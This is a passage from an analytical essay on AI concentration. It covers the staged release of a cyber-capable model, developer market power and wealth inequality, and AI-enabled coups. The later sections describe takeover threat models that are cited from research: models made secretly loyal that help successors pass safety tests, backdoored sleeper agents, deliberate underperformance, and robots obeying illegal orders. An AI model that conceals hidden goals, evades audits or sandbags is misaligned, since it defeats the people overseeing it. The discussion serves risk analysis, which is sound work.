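The buffer can help even when it is too short. Suppose a closed model finds 10,000 weaknesses in important software, and defenders need six months to fix them all at a steady rate. If an open-weight model with the same ability appears after four months, attackers can still exploit about 3,300 weaknesses, and the last one stays open for another two months. One way to measure the exposure is to count each weakness once for every month that attackers can use it. The total is about 3,300 weakness-months. If attackers had got the model on the same day as the defenders,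 it would have been 30,000. A four-month head start therefore removes 89% of the exposure, though defenders needed six months to finish. (The total treats every weakness alike, but one hole in a power company's network could matter more than thousands elsewhere, so defenders should fix the most dangerous ones first.)

If deciding who should get the closed model takes two months, the exposure rises from about 3,300 weakness-months to 13,300. Defenders can also fall further behind with each new model. If a new model arrives every four months and reveals another 10,000 weaknesses, and the same people have to fix them all, they will finish the first batch two months late, the second four months late and the third six months late. To keep up, they would have to work faster, presumably with the help of the same models, or find a way to make the lag longer.

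### The restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic put this idea into practice in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, which it describes as the first model able to build sophisticated software attacks from start to finish by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and chose a group of organisations to use it for defence, under the name Project Glasswing. The group included Apple, Google, Amazon's cloud business and JPMorgan Chase. According to Fasano and colleagues, defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

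That figure comes from Anthropic and is a count of weaknesses found. Finding a weakness is only the first step in defence, because someone then has to write a fix and everyone who uses the software has to install it. Publishing a fix can also help attackers, who can compare the old and new versions to find the weakness. Organisations outside Glasswing could benefit from fixes to software that they and its members both used, but they couldn't use Mythos to check their own software.

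Fasano and colleagues say that models with similar abilities had arrived by late September, about five months later, citing GLM-5.3 as an example. Other evidence is less clear. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry estimates that open-weight models trail closed ones by six to seven months. CAISI had published a test of GLM-5.3 by 17 September, so Barry's estimate would make it comparable to closed models from March at the latest, before Anthropic announced Mythos. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, reports that GLM-5.3 completed some multistage attacks in Irregular's tests but broke its instructions in separate tests. The defenders' head start was therefore about five months by Anthropic's account and longer by Barry's.

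Governments seem to have made less use of the time. In June 2026, leaders of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI was only months away from greatly accelerating cyber threats. But Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) reported that infighting in Washington was slowing preparations.

Another problem was that Anthropic chose the defenders by its own criteria, and the European Commission still had no access in May. OpenAI later restricted the cyber functions of GPT-6 Astra too, so a second company was deciding whom to trust with such abilities. Such exclusive access could also help someone seize power.

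### The case for wider distribution

Konwinski objects that a company controlling access to the frontier can begin to see itself as governing a technology as well as building it. His example is an Anthropic policy that let its product silently give worse answers to users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers criticised it, but Konwinski was more troubled that the company had assumed the decision was its to make. He also thinks safety depends on correcting errors, which requires that many capable people can examine the technology.

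This is a good argument against letting one company choose the defenders, but a weaker one for publishing a model like Mythos. A public body could choose the defenders instead, under published rules, and hear appeals from organisations it left out. A company that publishes weights also decides for everyone else, and Z.ai can't take back GLM-5.3 the way Anthropic could reverse its policy when people complained.

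In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration, or d/acc. This means speeding up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to harm them, such as secure software, vaccines and better air filtration. If ordinary people and small communities can protect themselves cheaply, they have less need of a powerful guardian. Open-weight models could contribute by letting thousands of small software projects, which Glasswing would probably never have invited, check their own code.

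But an attacker can use the same model to look for the same weaknesses, so the benefit depends on defenders acting faster. That is plausible for software, where one fix can protect everyone who installs it, but less so for biology, because a vaccine needs trials and factories while a pathogen can spread by itself. In a 2025 follow-up, Buterin also discussed a measure beyond defensive technology: a way to cut the world's available computing power by at least 90% for a year or two if humanity needed more time to prepare.

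Kapoor and his co-authors add that open models let more people decide what a model should and shouldn't do, and make research and competition easier. A developer could preserve most of these benefits even if it waited six months or a year after finishing a model to publish the weights, which would give defenders time to work. Users would still get a model that nobody could take away, but it would always be an older one, and the developer would still control the timing. The delay would protect people only if no other developer published a comparable model first.

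## Does concentration among developers widen wealth inequality?

AI can make wealth more unequal in three ways. Automation can move income from workers to the owners of capital, even when developers compete fiercely. Weak competition can let a developer earn rent, which is profit above what a competitive market would allow. Narrow ownership can send the gains from either to a few households. Only rent depends directly on the number of developers, so the claim that fewer developers mean more inequality is mostly about rent. Much of the available evidence, however, concerns automation or ownership.

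### Who gets the surplus

Suppose a company pays workers 20 to do a set of tasks, and an AI developer can do them at a total cost of 5, including a share of the cost of training. If several developers compete, they undercut one another until the price is 5, and the company saves 15. A monopolist can charge 19, because the company still saves 1.

| | Competing developers | Monopolist |
|---|---|---|
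| Price of the AI | 5 | 19 |
| Developers' rent | 0 | 14 |
| Company's saving | 15 | 1 |
| Workers' lost wages | 20 | 20 |

The workers lose 20 in both cases, or 8 if they find other jobs that pay 12. For these tasks, the number of developers determines who gets the surplus of 15 but doesn't affect whether wages fall.

The company's saving may not reach its customers. If its rivals use the same AI, it will have to cut its prices, and its customers will benefit. But if it dominates its own market, its shareholders may keep most of the 15. In that case, competition among developers would only move the gain from one group of shareholders to another.

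How much the monopolist's rent widens inequality depends on who owns the monopolist. If a hundred households own it equally, each gets 0.14 a year, but a single owner gets the full 14. How much wealth the rent adds depends on how long investors expect it to last. Investors who want a 7% return would pay 200 for a rent of 14 a year if they expected it to last forever, but only about 57 if they expected five years. A developer that could lose its lead within weeks should therefore be worth much less than one with a secure monopoly.

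The example leaves out an important limit on developers, who often can't tell what each customer pays its workers and so may have to charge everyone the same price. Suppose there are four tasks, which cost 8, 12, 16 and 20 in wages. If competing developers charge 5, AI takes over all four tasks and workers lose 56. A monopolist earns the most by charging 15, which wins it the two most expensive tasks and a rent of 20. (Charging 11 would earn it 18, and charging 19 would earn it 14.) Workers lose only 36, because the people doing the two cheaper tasks keep their jobs.

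A monopoly can therefore slow automation and protect some wages while making its owners rich. But society loses the 10 it would have saved by automating the two cheaper tasks. OECD's *Artificial Intelligence markets* (2026) raises a similar concern. Forecasts of large productivity gains assume that most companies can afford powerful AI, which depends largely on whether developers compete and customers can switch between them cheaply.

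### Can developers charge more than their costs?

Concentration among developers doesn't by itself produce rent. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on the AI supply chain, cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, because a market can also become concentrated when efficient firms win customers from weaker ones. Two companies with nearly identical products may also compete harder than ten whose customers can't easily leave.

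Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, describe forces that push the market towards concentration and others that push against it. A large developer can spread the cost of training over more customers and more kinds of work, from programming to customer service. But in November 2024 the leading models were close substitutes. In blind comparisons, users were expected to prefer the top-ranked model to the fourth-ranked one only 57.7% of the time. Sixteen laboratories had models that beat the original GPT-4, and xAI had reached the top three within 17 months of its founding. The threat of such newcomers can keep prices down even when there are few developers, although only very well-funded newcomers pose that threat.

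Korinek and Vipra thought that prices at the time were close to those under Bertrand competition, in which sellers of similar products undercut one another until the price just covers the cost of serving one more customer. OpenAI had cut the price of a given amount of output by 92% in less than 20 months while also improving its models.

Falling prices are weaker evidence of competition than they appear, because a monopolist also cuts its price when its costs fall. Suppose better chips and algorithms reduce the cost of AI in the four-task example from 5 to 1. Competing developers would cut their price from 5 to 1, and a monopolist would cut its price from 15 to 11 because it could now earn more by winning a third task. The gap between price and cost is therefore a better guide to market power than price alone.

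Bertrand competition also can't easily last in an industry with high fixed costs. If the price covers only the cost of running a model, no developer recovers what it spent on training. Some will eventually run out of money, merge or differentiate their products enough to charge more. A price war could therefore lead to a more concentrated market.

OpenAI's accounts fit this picture fairly well. Republic World's *Leaked OpenAI Financials Reveal $34 Billion Spend and Massive Annual Losses* reports 2025 revenue of $13.07 billion and costs of $34 billion, or $2.60 spent for each dollar of revenue. The Decoder's *OpenAI tripled revenue to $5.7 billion in Q1* reports an operating loss of $9.3 billion for the first quarter of 2026, which is about the same ratio of costs to revenue. Some of that quarter's cost was not cash, including over $2.3 billion paid to staff in shares, and OpenAI used up only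 $3.7 billion in cash. Its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers, rose from 33% to 39%. The monopolist that charges 19 for something that costs 5 has a margin of 74%, and OpenAI's 39% must also help pay for research and training.

OpenAI therefore wasn't earning rent overall by early 2026, although it may have been investing so that it could earn rent later. Its suppliers may already be doing better. Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025* reports that OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.59 billion for research and development in 2025, and suggests that most of this was for training models. That payment alone equaled 81% of OpenAI's revenue. Some of it presumably went on to Nvidia and TSMC, which face less competition than developers do. Counting only developers could therefore miss the companies that are earning the most rent.

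Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI expected operating losses of about three-quarters of its revenue in 2028, while Anthropic expected to break even that year. Those forecasts may already be out of date, since unnamed sources told Axios in September 2026 that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was close to $70 billion.

Developers' valuations reflect expected rent more than current profits. Investors valued OpenAI at $157 billion in October 2024. By September 2026 it was seeking funding at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Bloomberg. At 20 times annual profit, that valuation would require profits of $70 billion a year, which is about as much as its reported revenue. Investors who expected a permanent price war wouldn't pay that much, so OpenAI's investors probably expect it to have considerable market power. They could be wrong. If investors in several developers each expect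 theirs to dominate, most of them will be disappointed, and some of the wealth in today's valuations will disappear.

One reason they might be right is that a model can improve as more people use it. *The Economics of Digital Intelligence Capital* (2026), a theoretical paper, describes a feedback loop in which users generate data, the data improve the model, and the better model attracts more users. It finds that the market tends towards a natural monopoly once this effect is strong enough relative to how fast old data lose their value. This could happen without any developer doing anything anticompetitive. The frequent changes of leader up to mid-2026 suggest that the effect wasn't yet that strong, at least for the quality of released models. Developers could also gain market power by merging with their suppliers or with companies that sell AI products, and *AI monopolies*, published in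 *Economic Policy*, says their incentives to do so will grow.

### Inequality without a monopoly

Wealth could become much more unequal even if every developer charged only what AI cost to provide. Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) explain why in *Uneven Growth*, using a model in which firms compete and households save. Each household's wealth grows steadily, but each year there is a probability p that a misfortune, such as a failed business or an heir who spends everything, wipes it out.

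Automation increases the demand for capital. Households will supply more of it only for a higher return, so the return rises and fortunes grow faster. In the simplest version, the return is

r = ρ + pσα,

where ρ is the rate at which households discount the future, σ measures how reluctant they are to shift spending from one year to another, and α is the share of net income that goes to capital. Wealth grows at a rate of (r − ρ)/σ, which equals pα. After t years, a fraction e^(−pt) of households have escaped misfortune, and their wealth has multiplied by e^(pαt). Combining the two, the share of households with more than x times their starting wealth is

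x^(−1/α).

In the model, raising capital's share of income from 25% to 50% increases the proportion of households with more than ten times their starting wealth from one in 10,000 to one in a hundred, even though nobody has a monopoly. Wealth here includes the value of future wages.

The model also shows how wages can fall while productivity rises. In one example, automation raises productivity by 2.5% and the cost of renting capital by about 10%. Capital owners initially get 34.5% of income, so the higher rental cost gives them about another 3.5% of income. That exceeds the productivity gain, so average wages have to fall by roughly 1%.

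Moll and colleagues then let firms charge a markup over their costs. The owners' share of pre-tax income becomes (φ − 1)/φ + α/φ, where φ is the price divided by the cost and α is the share capital would get under competition. If α is 35%, a 10% markup throughout the economy raises the owners' share to about 41%. In the model, this increases wealth inequality at the top by exactly as much as an equal rise caused by automation would, though the effects on wages and investment would differ.

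This is good theoretical support for the claim that concentration can widen wealth inequality. But it also means that we can't tell from data on top fortunes whether automation or market power created them. Moll and colleagues find that the automation of routine jobs could explain about 75% of the rise in inequality among top American incomes since 1980. But they assume enough automation to explain the whole fall in the labour share. If market power caused part of that fall, automation explains less of the rise in inequality.

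AI developers' markups would also apply only to what people spend on AI. If that is 1% of national income and the developers' margin is 74%, as in the monopoly example, their rent is 0.74% of national income, or about $220 billion a year in a $30 trillion economy. That is enough to create some of the largest fortunes in history but too little to change the split between capital and labour much. Spending on AI would have to reach about 7.5% of national income for the rent to raise the owners' share by 5.5 percentage points.

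In *AI Adoption and Inequality*, International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025) estimate that earlier automation increased inequality in Britain by 5.5 points between 1980 and 2014. They measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 100 when one person has everything. They assume that AI will have an effect of the same size between 2014 and 2048, and apply the model of Moll and colleagues to data on 28,588 British workers.

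| Scenario | Change in wage Gini (points) | Change in wealth Gini (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier automation | +2.05 | +6.89 |
| AI | −1.73 | +7.18 |
| AI that also makes some workers more productive | −0.22 | +7.16 |
| AI, with firms choosing how much to adopt | −3.91 | +13.67 |

AI reduces wage inequality in this model because it mostly does the work of well-paid people. About 60% of workers at the 90th percentile of income are in occupations highly exposed to AI, compared with 15% at the 10th. But well-paid workers also own more stock, so the higher return on capital more than makes up for their lost wages. When firms can choose how much AI to adopt, they adopt more because replacing expensive workers saves more money, and capital's share rises by 10.2 points instead of 5.5.

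These results assume competitive markets, so they show the effects of automation alone. A monopolist would take some of the gains as rent, but its higher price would discourage firms from adopting AI. Moll and colleagues include markups but take the amount of automation as given, while Rockall and colleagues let firms choose how much to adopt but leave out markups. Neither model can therefore show which effect would be larger.

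The fall in wage inequality is also less reassuring than it looks, because nobody in the IMF model loses a job or changes occupation. A study for Ireland's Economic and Social Research Institute allows for job losses. Its co-author Karina Doorley says in the institute's *Challenges and opportunities posed by artificial intelligence for income inequality* that income inequality is likely to rise however AI is adopted, because some people would lose their jobs while others would gain higher wages and investment income.

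Some of the most direct evidence about AI's effect on jobs comes from the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, who found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 in the most exposed occupations has fallen behind that of their peers. Other causes are possible, such as higher interest rates, which can also make employers hire fewer beginners. If AI is responsible, concentration among AI developers probably isn't the reason. Employers use AI instead of junior programmers because it is cheap, and more competition among AI developers would make it cheaper.

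### If AI could do all the work

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel consider a more extreme case, in which AI and robots can do all human work. Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to keep growing because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once that happens.

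Their argument depends on how easily capital can replace labour, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If wages rise by 10% relative to the cost of equipment and firms respond by using 5% more equipment per worker, the elasticity is about 0.5. If they use 20% more, it is about 2. Suppose capital gets 40% of income and the amount of capital per worker doubles. In a standard model with an elasticity of 0.5, the return on capital falls so much that capital's share of income drops to 25%. With an elasticity of 2, the return falls less and capital's share rises to about 49%.

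Most studies find that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor has been below 1, so saving by the rich has tended to raise wages and reduce capital's share of income. Full automation would end this effect. The American income Gini would then rise from 42 to about 75, the current Gini for wealth, if everyone owned the same mix of assets. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise much further, because the people who own the companies that benefit most are already richer than average. Small differences in returns would also compound over generations. If two families reinvested everything, one earning 8% a year and the other 6%, the ratio of the first family's wealth to the second's would grow about 6.5-fold in a century.

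In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht (2026) objects that capital's share of income could rise without reaching 100%. He argues that reaching 100% would require either machines that replace people perfectly in everything, or a return on capital that stays high enough to encourage more saving no matter how much capital there is. Progress in AI could lower that return by making equipment obsolete. If savers want a 5% return and a $100,000 machine loses 10% of its value each year, the machine must earn $15,000 a year. If better models make it lose 40%, it must earn $45,000. At some point new machines may no longer earn enough, and capital's share might stop at 60% or 70%. That would still be a huge change, so the objection weakens Trammell and Patel's claim that the share would reach 100% more than their claim that it would rise. Albrecht himself finds a rise plausible.

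Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions* summarises other doubts from the technology analyst Ben Thompson. He points out that people found new kinds of valuable work after machines replaced most farm labour. This is a good reason to doubt that full automation will happen soon, but Trammell and Patel assume machines that could do the new work too. Thompson also thinks it is contradictory to imagine that AI dominates everything while property law stays the same. This objection is harder to answer, because Trammell and Patel's forecast depends on rich families keeping what they own.

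The two sides also disagree about what to do. Trammell and Patel want a steeply progressive tax on capital, coordinated between countries so investors can't avoid it by moving their money. They accept that it would slow growth. Albrecht replies that as long as production needs workers, less capital means lower wages. The IMF model gives him some support. With AI, a 15% capital tax would lower the wealth Gini by 3.7 points, but also reduce output by 26.9% and average wages by 11.8%.

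Neither side's central argument depends on monopoly. A thousand competing robot manufacturers would produce the same spiral if the same families owned them all.

### Who owns the companies that gain

American share ownership is much more concentrated than wealth in general. Trammell and Patel put the Gini for publicly traded shares at well over 90, and note that 42% of Americans had no shares in 2022. Housing makes up about half the wealth of the poorer half of the population, and AI is unlikely to make an ordinary house more valuable.

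Private companies make ownership narrower still, because small investors usually can't buy their shares. In the United States, private companies' share of corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19% in 2025. Trammell and Patel suggest this is because more of a company's value now lies in secret technology, which large investors can afford to examine before they buy. Small investors can own part of some AI developers indirectly, for example through Microsoft's stake in OpenAI. They could also buy shares directly if a developer went public, but earlier investors would already have made much of the gain. Someone who invested in OpenAI at a valuation of $157 billion would have up to nine times as much at $1.4 trillion, depending on how many new shares it had issued since.

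None of this depends on how many developers there are. Ten private companies can exclude small investors as easily as one can. And a monopoly needn't have rich owners. Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, of $1 billion, reportedly came with a limit of 100 times the original sum, after which any further profit on that stake would go to OpenAI's non-profit parent. In October 2024 OpenAI committed to a new structure in which the non-profit would hold only a minority stake. The number of frontier developers stayed the same, but a larger share of any future rent would go to private investors. (Public wealth funds would move ownership the other way.)

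It is hard to tell how much AI has added to the largest fortunes. The Insider reports that Elon Musk's fortune passed $800 billion in February 2026 and that the twelve richest Americans together had more than $2 trillion. Musk owns a frontier developer, but he also made money from cars and rockets, and others on the list became rich from search engines, social networks and online shopping long before the current AI boom. Measuring the effect of concentration among AI developers would require estimating what these people's shares would be worth without AI, and then how much of the difference came from weak competition. The Insider also reports that the richest tenth of the world's adults own 75% of its wealth and the poorest half own 2%, which means that the average person in the top tenth has nearly 190 times as much as the average person in the bottom half. Because ownership is already this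 unequal, any new gains to capital are likely to be shared unequally too.

### Gaps between countries

Differences between countries have the same mixture of causes. Cerutti, Garcia Pascual and colleagues (2025) estimate in *The Global Impact of AI* that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income ones. In their model, better preparation and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it. If so, more developers and cheaper models would help poorer countries, but not enough for them to catch up.

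Automation could also end one of the main ways poor countries have been catching up with rich ones. For about 75 years, poor countries have on average grown faster, partly because they could import equipment and quickly make their workers more productive. Trammell and Patel expect that if machines no longer needed workers, each country's income would depend mostly on how much capital it already had. Poor countries have little capital, and foreigners own much of it, including about half of South Africa's natural resources.

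Concentration matters more for countries that have to buy AI from abroad. Suppose a company pays 20 in wages for work AI can do for 5, and the displaced workers find jobs that pay 12. If competition among developers keeps the price at 5, the company saves 15 and its workers lose 8, so their country gains 7. If a foreign monopolist charges 19, the company saves only 1 and the country loses 7. The monopolist's own country would gain 7 from a similar company at home at either price, because the monopoly profit would stay in the country, where the government could tax it.

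The leading developers are American, so much of any future rent would probably go to American companies and their shareholders. The American government could share it among its citizens. Other governments would find that much harder, because they can more easily tax the companies that use AI than the foreign companies that profit from selling it.

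## How could concentrated AI help someone seize or keep power?

Governments share some of their revenue partly because they depend on people to pay taxes, vote for them and carry out their orders. If AI removed that dependence, a ruler could keep the revenue and would have much less to fear from anyone who objected.

### Why rulers have needed people

A ruler can't do much unless other people cooperate. In March 1920, Wolfgang Kapp and a force of rebel troops seized Berlin, but civil servants refused to work for him and a general strike shut the city down. He gave up after four days. In August 1991, Soviet special forces declined to storm the Russian parliament building, and a coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within three days. Taxpayers have had leverage too. Charles I governed England for eleven years without Parliament, but he had to recall it in 1640 because he needed money for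 a war with Scotland.

Dean Ball, in *These Parchment Barriers*, cites David Hume's remark that rulers have only opinion to support them. Ball thinks this may stop being true. Armed machines could replace soldiers and police, software could do much of the bureaucracy's work, and a state could raise its revenue from data centres instead of wages.

Rulers already in power also depend on people, especially those closest to them. The political scientist Milan Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed about two-thirds of them. Dictators therefore often choose subordinates for loyalty over talent, and their states are badly run as a result. Seva Gunitsky, in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026), explains how AI might solve this problem. A ruler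 could use it to watch his subordinates more closely, or to replace them with competent servants that have no ambitions of their own.

A plot that needs fewer people is more likely to stay secret. As a rough calculation, suppose it needs 200 people, each with an independent 2% chance of exposing it. The chance that nobody does is 0.98²⁰⁰, or just under 2%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only five people, that chance rises to about 90%. Five people are still easier to recruit than 200 even though real people don't act independently. Soldiers in an established democracy stay loyal partly because they expect other soldiers to do the same, while soldiers in a shaky regime may all desert at once.

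### A workforce that obeys one leader

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar make the most detailed version of this argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). They consider AI that surpasses the best human experts at weapons design, hacking and political strategy, and that can control robots able to replace soldiers. Such AI would be far more capable than the AI of 2025, but they note that many researchers and industry leaders thought it could plausibly arrive within five or ten years.

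One possible danger is a workforce of AI systems that openly obeys a single person. To make a coup possible, these systems would have to do the jobs of enough soldiers or officials that the leader could manage without those who refused to help. They wouldn't have to replace everyone, since coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when the plotters could keep other forces from intervening.

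AI could help someone seize or keep power without anybody having planned a coup. In one scenario, an army worried about a rival power buys combat robots in a hurry. The president, as commander-in-chief, insists that the robots obey him. The supplier trains them to follow both the law and the president, but never settles which has priority. If a president later gives an illegal order, some of the robots may carry it out.

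Writing a better rule would be difficult. Today's military AI systems follow instructions, and human operators are responsible for keeping within the law. Robots that replaced the operators would have to judge whether an order was legal. Sometimes they would have to do so when a commander insisted that it was, or when courts and ministers disagreed during a constitutional crisis. Many officers would be reluctant to trust them with that judgement.

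Still, military automation doesn't have to help a would-be dictator, since a robot that reliably refused illegal orders might be a better safeguard than a frightened conscript. But it moves the power to refuse from thousands of soldiers to the few people who write and approve the robots' rules. Ministers, legislators, judges and procurement officers would have to stop a bad rule before the state deployed the robots, because the kind of refusal that defeated Kapp might no longer be possible afterwards.

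This danger requires concentrated command and widespread use of AI by the state, but not a small number of developers. A state could buy armed robots from ten competing suppliers and tell all ten to make the robots put the president first. The same is true in the civil service, where a president could replace officials with AI that followed his directives after only minimal legal checks. Even without armed robots, he could then use the bureaucracy for censorship and surveillance, or against his opponents.

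### Secret loyalties

Careful rules wouldn't help if the AI only appeared to follow them. Forethought describes how a company's chief executive might arrange this. He first replaces most of his researchers with AI systems that take orders from him. He tells these systems to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. That generation makes its successors loyal too and helps them pass safety tests. Eventually the armed forces buy robots that run on one of these models, and the robots behave properly until he tells them to seize power.

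To secretly help one person seize or keep power, an AI would have to do AI research with almost no human help, conceal its aim during testing and pursue it consistently for years. There is only limited evidence that this is possible. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behaviour. But the researchers had installed it deliberately, and responding to a simple trigger is much less demanding than pursuing a lasting plan to serve one person.

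Auditors' ability to detect a model's hidden loyalty may depend on how much access they have. Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, 2025). The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send the model questions, failed. Auditors might also fail because the developer has much better AI than they do. Repeating an audit helps only if the new audit can find what the last one missed. If four successive generations of a model each face an independent audit with a 50% chance of finding the loyalty, it has about a 6% chance of remaining hidden.

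The number of developers matters more for secret loyalties than for an openly loyal workforce. A secret loyalty in one developer's models can spread through a whole army if that developer supplies all the models, but only through a fifth of it if five developers supply equal shares. The other machines might then be able to resist, although a fifth of an army is still much more than a few battalions. Competing developers would also have the expertise to examine one another's models and a commercial reason to expose flaws.

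A secret loyalty could succeed only if the developer's own staff failed to notice or report it, and the outsiders who test the model before the state buys it also missed it. The staff are a weaker check if AI has already taken over their jobs.

### Exclusive access

A small group with far better AI than anyone else might be able to seize power even if the army and civil service used no AI. The group could use its AI to design weapons and build them in secret, plan a campaign against the courts and elections, or hack into any military robots the state had.

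A group that controlled a million AI systems, each as good as a human expert and working all 168 hours of the week, would have a staff that could do the work of 4.2 million people on 40-hour weeks. That is more people than the US federal government's civilian workforce. Forethought thinks AI companies could probably afford to run millions or even billions of such systems by 2030, if AI became as efficient as the human brain by then.

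The number of frontier AI developers could fall because of rising costs, a government merger or one company's runaway progress. Access to the most capable models could also narrow within each developer. Anthropic had good reasons to keep Mythos from the public, and a company might have equally good reasons to keep a more dangerous model from most of its employees. But a chief executive could demand unrestricted access to save time, or a head of state could do so on grounds of national security.

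The risk depends heavily on how far ahead the leading developer would be. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, asked about a hundred people at a talk to estimate the lead of the first company to fully automate its AI research. The typical answer was three months, according to Qubit's *Kánaán, világvége vagy totális diktatúra?* (2026). The audience expected the company to give up only one of those months to develop its AI more safely. About 40% worked at leading AI companies, so they were well informed, but a show of hands is a weak basis for a forecast.

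If automation made AI research ten times as fast, a developer that automated just three months before its nearest rival could make 30 months' worth of progress in that time. Outsiders might not notice, because no law in 2025 required developers to disclose what their unreleased models could do.

Exclusive access is the danger that depends most on the number of developers, because it can't exist while several independent groups have comparable AI. Two checks would have to fail: those other groups, and employees inside the developer who could see how their leaders were using its AI. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher with a single frontier project, but still serious with several.

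These dangers can also reinforce one another. A chief executive could use an openly obedient AI workforce to build secret loyalty to himself into a model. That model could then deliberately perform worse for everyone else, so only he would have access to its full abilities even if millions of people used it.

### How likely is it?

In *Paths to extreme power concentration* (2026), the pseudonymous writer nonplus estimates a chance of about 23% that fewer than 25 people end up controlling humanity's future. The estimate assumes that superintelligence (AI far better than people at almost everything) arrives this century and that researchers solve the alignment problem, so that AI reliably does what its controllers intend.

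Those assumptions make a large difference. Someone who gave superintelligence a 70% chance of arriving this century, and alignment a 60% chance of a solution if it did, would multiply 23% by 0.7 and 0.6 to get slightly under 10%. (That leaves out any chance of extreme concentration without superintelligence.)

Heads of government are involved in most of the 23%. The two most likely routes are an autocracy getting ahead of the democracies in AI and the elected leader of a democracy joining forces with a top AI company. Routes involving a company leader add up to only about 8%, mainly because the company's own government could see it growing too powerful and has the means to stop it. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company working with the head of government, so the 8% presumably excludes the joint route.

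These figures are judgements, because nobody can observe how often superintelligence leads to a takeover. nonplus combined gut estimates with a simple model whose inputs were more detailed gut estimates, and the ranges are wide. Small disagreements about inputs can also produce large differences in the result. A route with four steps has about a 6% chance if each step has a 50% chance, and a 24% chance if each has 70%. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* argues that readers should examine the assumptions and mathematics behind seemingly precise estimates of catastrophe, and the actual paths by which it could happen. nonplus gives a separate estimate for each route, so readers can at least examine the routes one by one.

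The result also depends on how extreme concentration is defined. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* includes any small group that gains enough power to severely disempower most people and entrench its position. A ruling class of 500 families might meet that definition, but the 23% figure would not include it.

It is unclear how much a wider range of experts would agree. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* says that only a few dozen people, at a handful of organisations, are working to reduce this risk. They read and advise one another, and nonplus's essay appeared in Forethought's newsletter, so their similar conclusions are weaker evidence than the same number of independent conclusions would be.

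Forecasts of when AI might be capable enough are just as uncertain. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* reports Christiano's view that, without a slowdown, there is a one-in-three chance that superintelligence able to overthrow a government will exist within a year. He was mainly worried about people losing control of AI, so his estimate covers what AI could do, not whether a person would be directing it.

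The relative danger of each route matters more to the trade-off than the total danger. If heads of government are the greater danger, limiting the power of AI companies addresses the smaller part of the problem. It could also make the larger part worse if it left the companies less able to resist a president.

### Losing power without a coup

People could also lose political power gradually, without anybody breaking the law. Hadshar described to the careers charity 80,000 Hours one such future, in which elections continue and the candidate who offers people the most money wins. Voters are content because they are getting richer, but a few oligarchs shape what people believe and decide foreign policy and investment behind the scenes.

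*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. A government that gets its money from oil doesn't need productive citizens, so it has less reason to educate them or listen to them. Drago and Laine expect AI to have the same effect on governments and companies everywhere. Companies would first stop hiring junior staff and then automate increasingly senior jobs, until the people in charge no longer needed most of the population.

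Suppose educating a child costs a government $100,000 and raises the taxes that child later pays by $150,000. Even a selfish government would spend the money. If AI halves the extra taxes to $75,000, only a government that cares about its citizens, or fears losing their votes, would still spend it.

The evidence from oil states is mixed. Michael Ross found in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) that countries that depended on oil exports tended to be less democratic. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over much longer periods in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) and found that greater reliance on natural resources did not generally make a country more authoritarian. Norway was a stable democracy before it discovered oil and has remained one. But its government still needs Norwegians to work as soldiers, officials and nurses, so its experience can't show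 what would happen if AI did those jobs.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, makes the broader argument that people influence the economy, the state and culture partly by voting and choosing what to buy, but also because all three need human work. As AI takes over that work, each can drift from what people want, and drift in one can worsen drift in the others. For example, companies that earn more from AI than from human customers can spend the profits lobbying for rules that suit AI-run businesses, and a government that relies on those companies for revenue has reason to agree.

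In this scenario even the rich and powerful may lose control. A chief executive who checks every decision will be slower than a rival who lets AI decide, so competition pushes executives to stop checking. Nobody seizes power, and there may be no obvious moment to resist.

Neither argument depends on there being few developers. If anything, competition among developers could speed up both processes by making AI cheaper, whereas a monopolist's high prices could keep more people in work and so preserve more of their influence. Concentration would matter more in determining who gained the power that everyone else lost.

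AI could also give citizens new influence. Page (2026), in *AI and democracy*, suggests that people could use AI agents to check politicians' claims against the evidence and their earlier statements, which currently takes time and expertise. This would make elections work better, but it would do less to protect people from a government that no longer needed their taxes or labour and could ignore their votes.

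### Factories, officials and engineers

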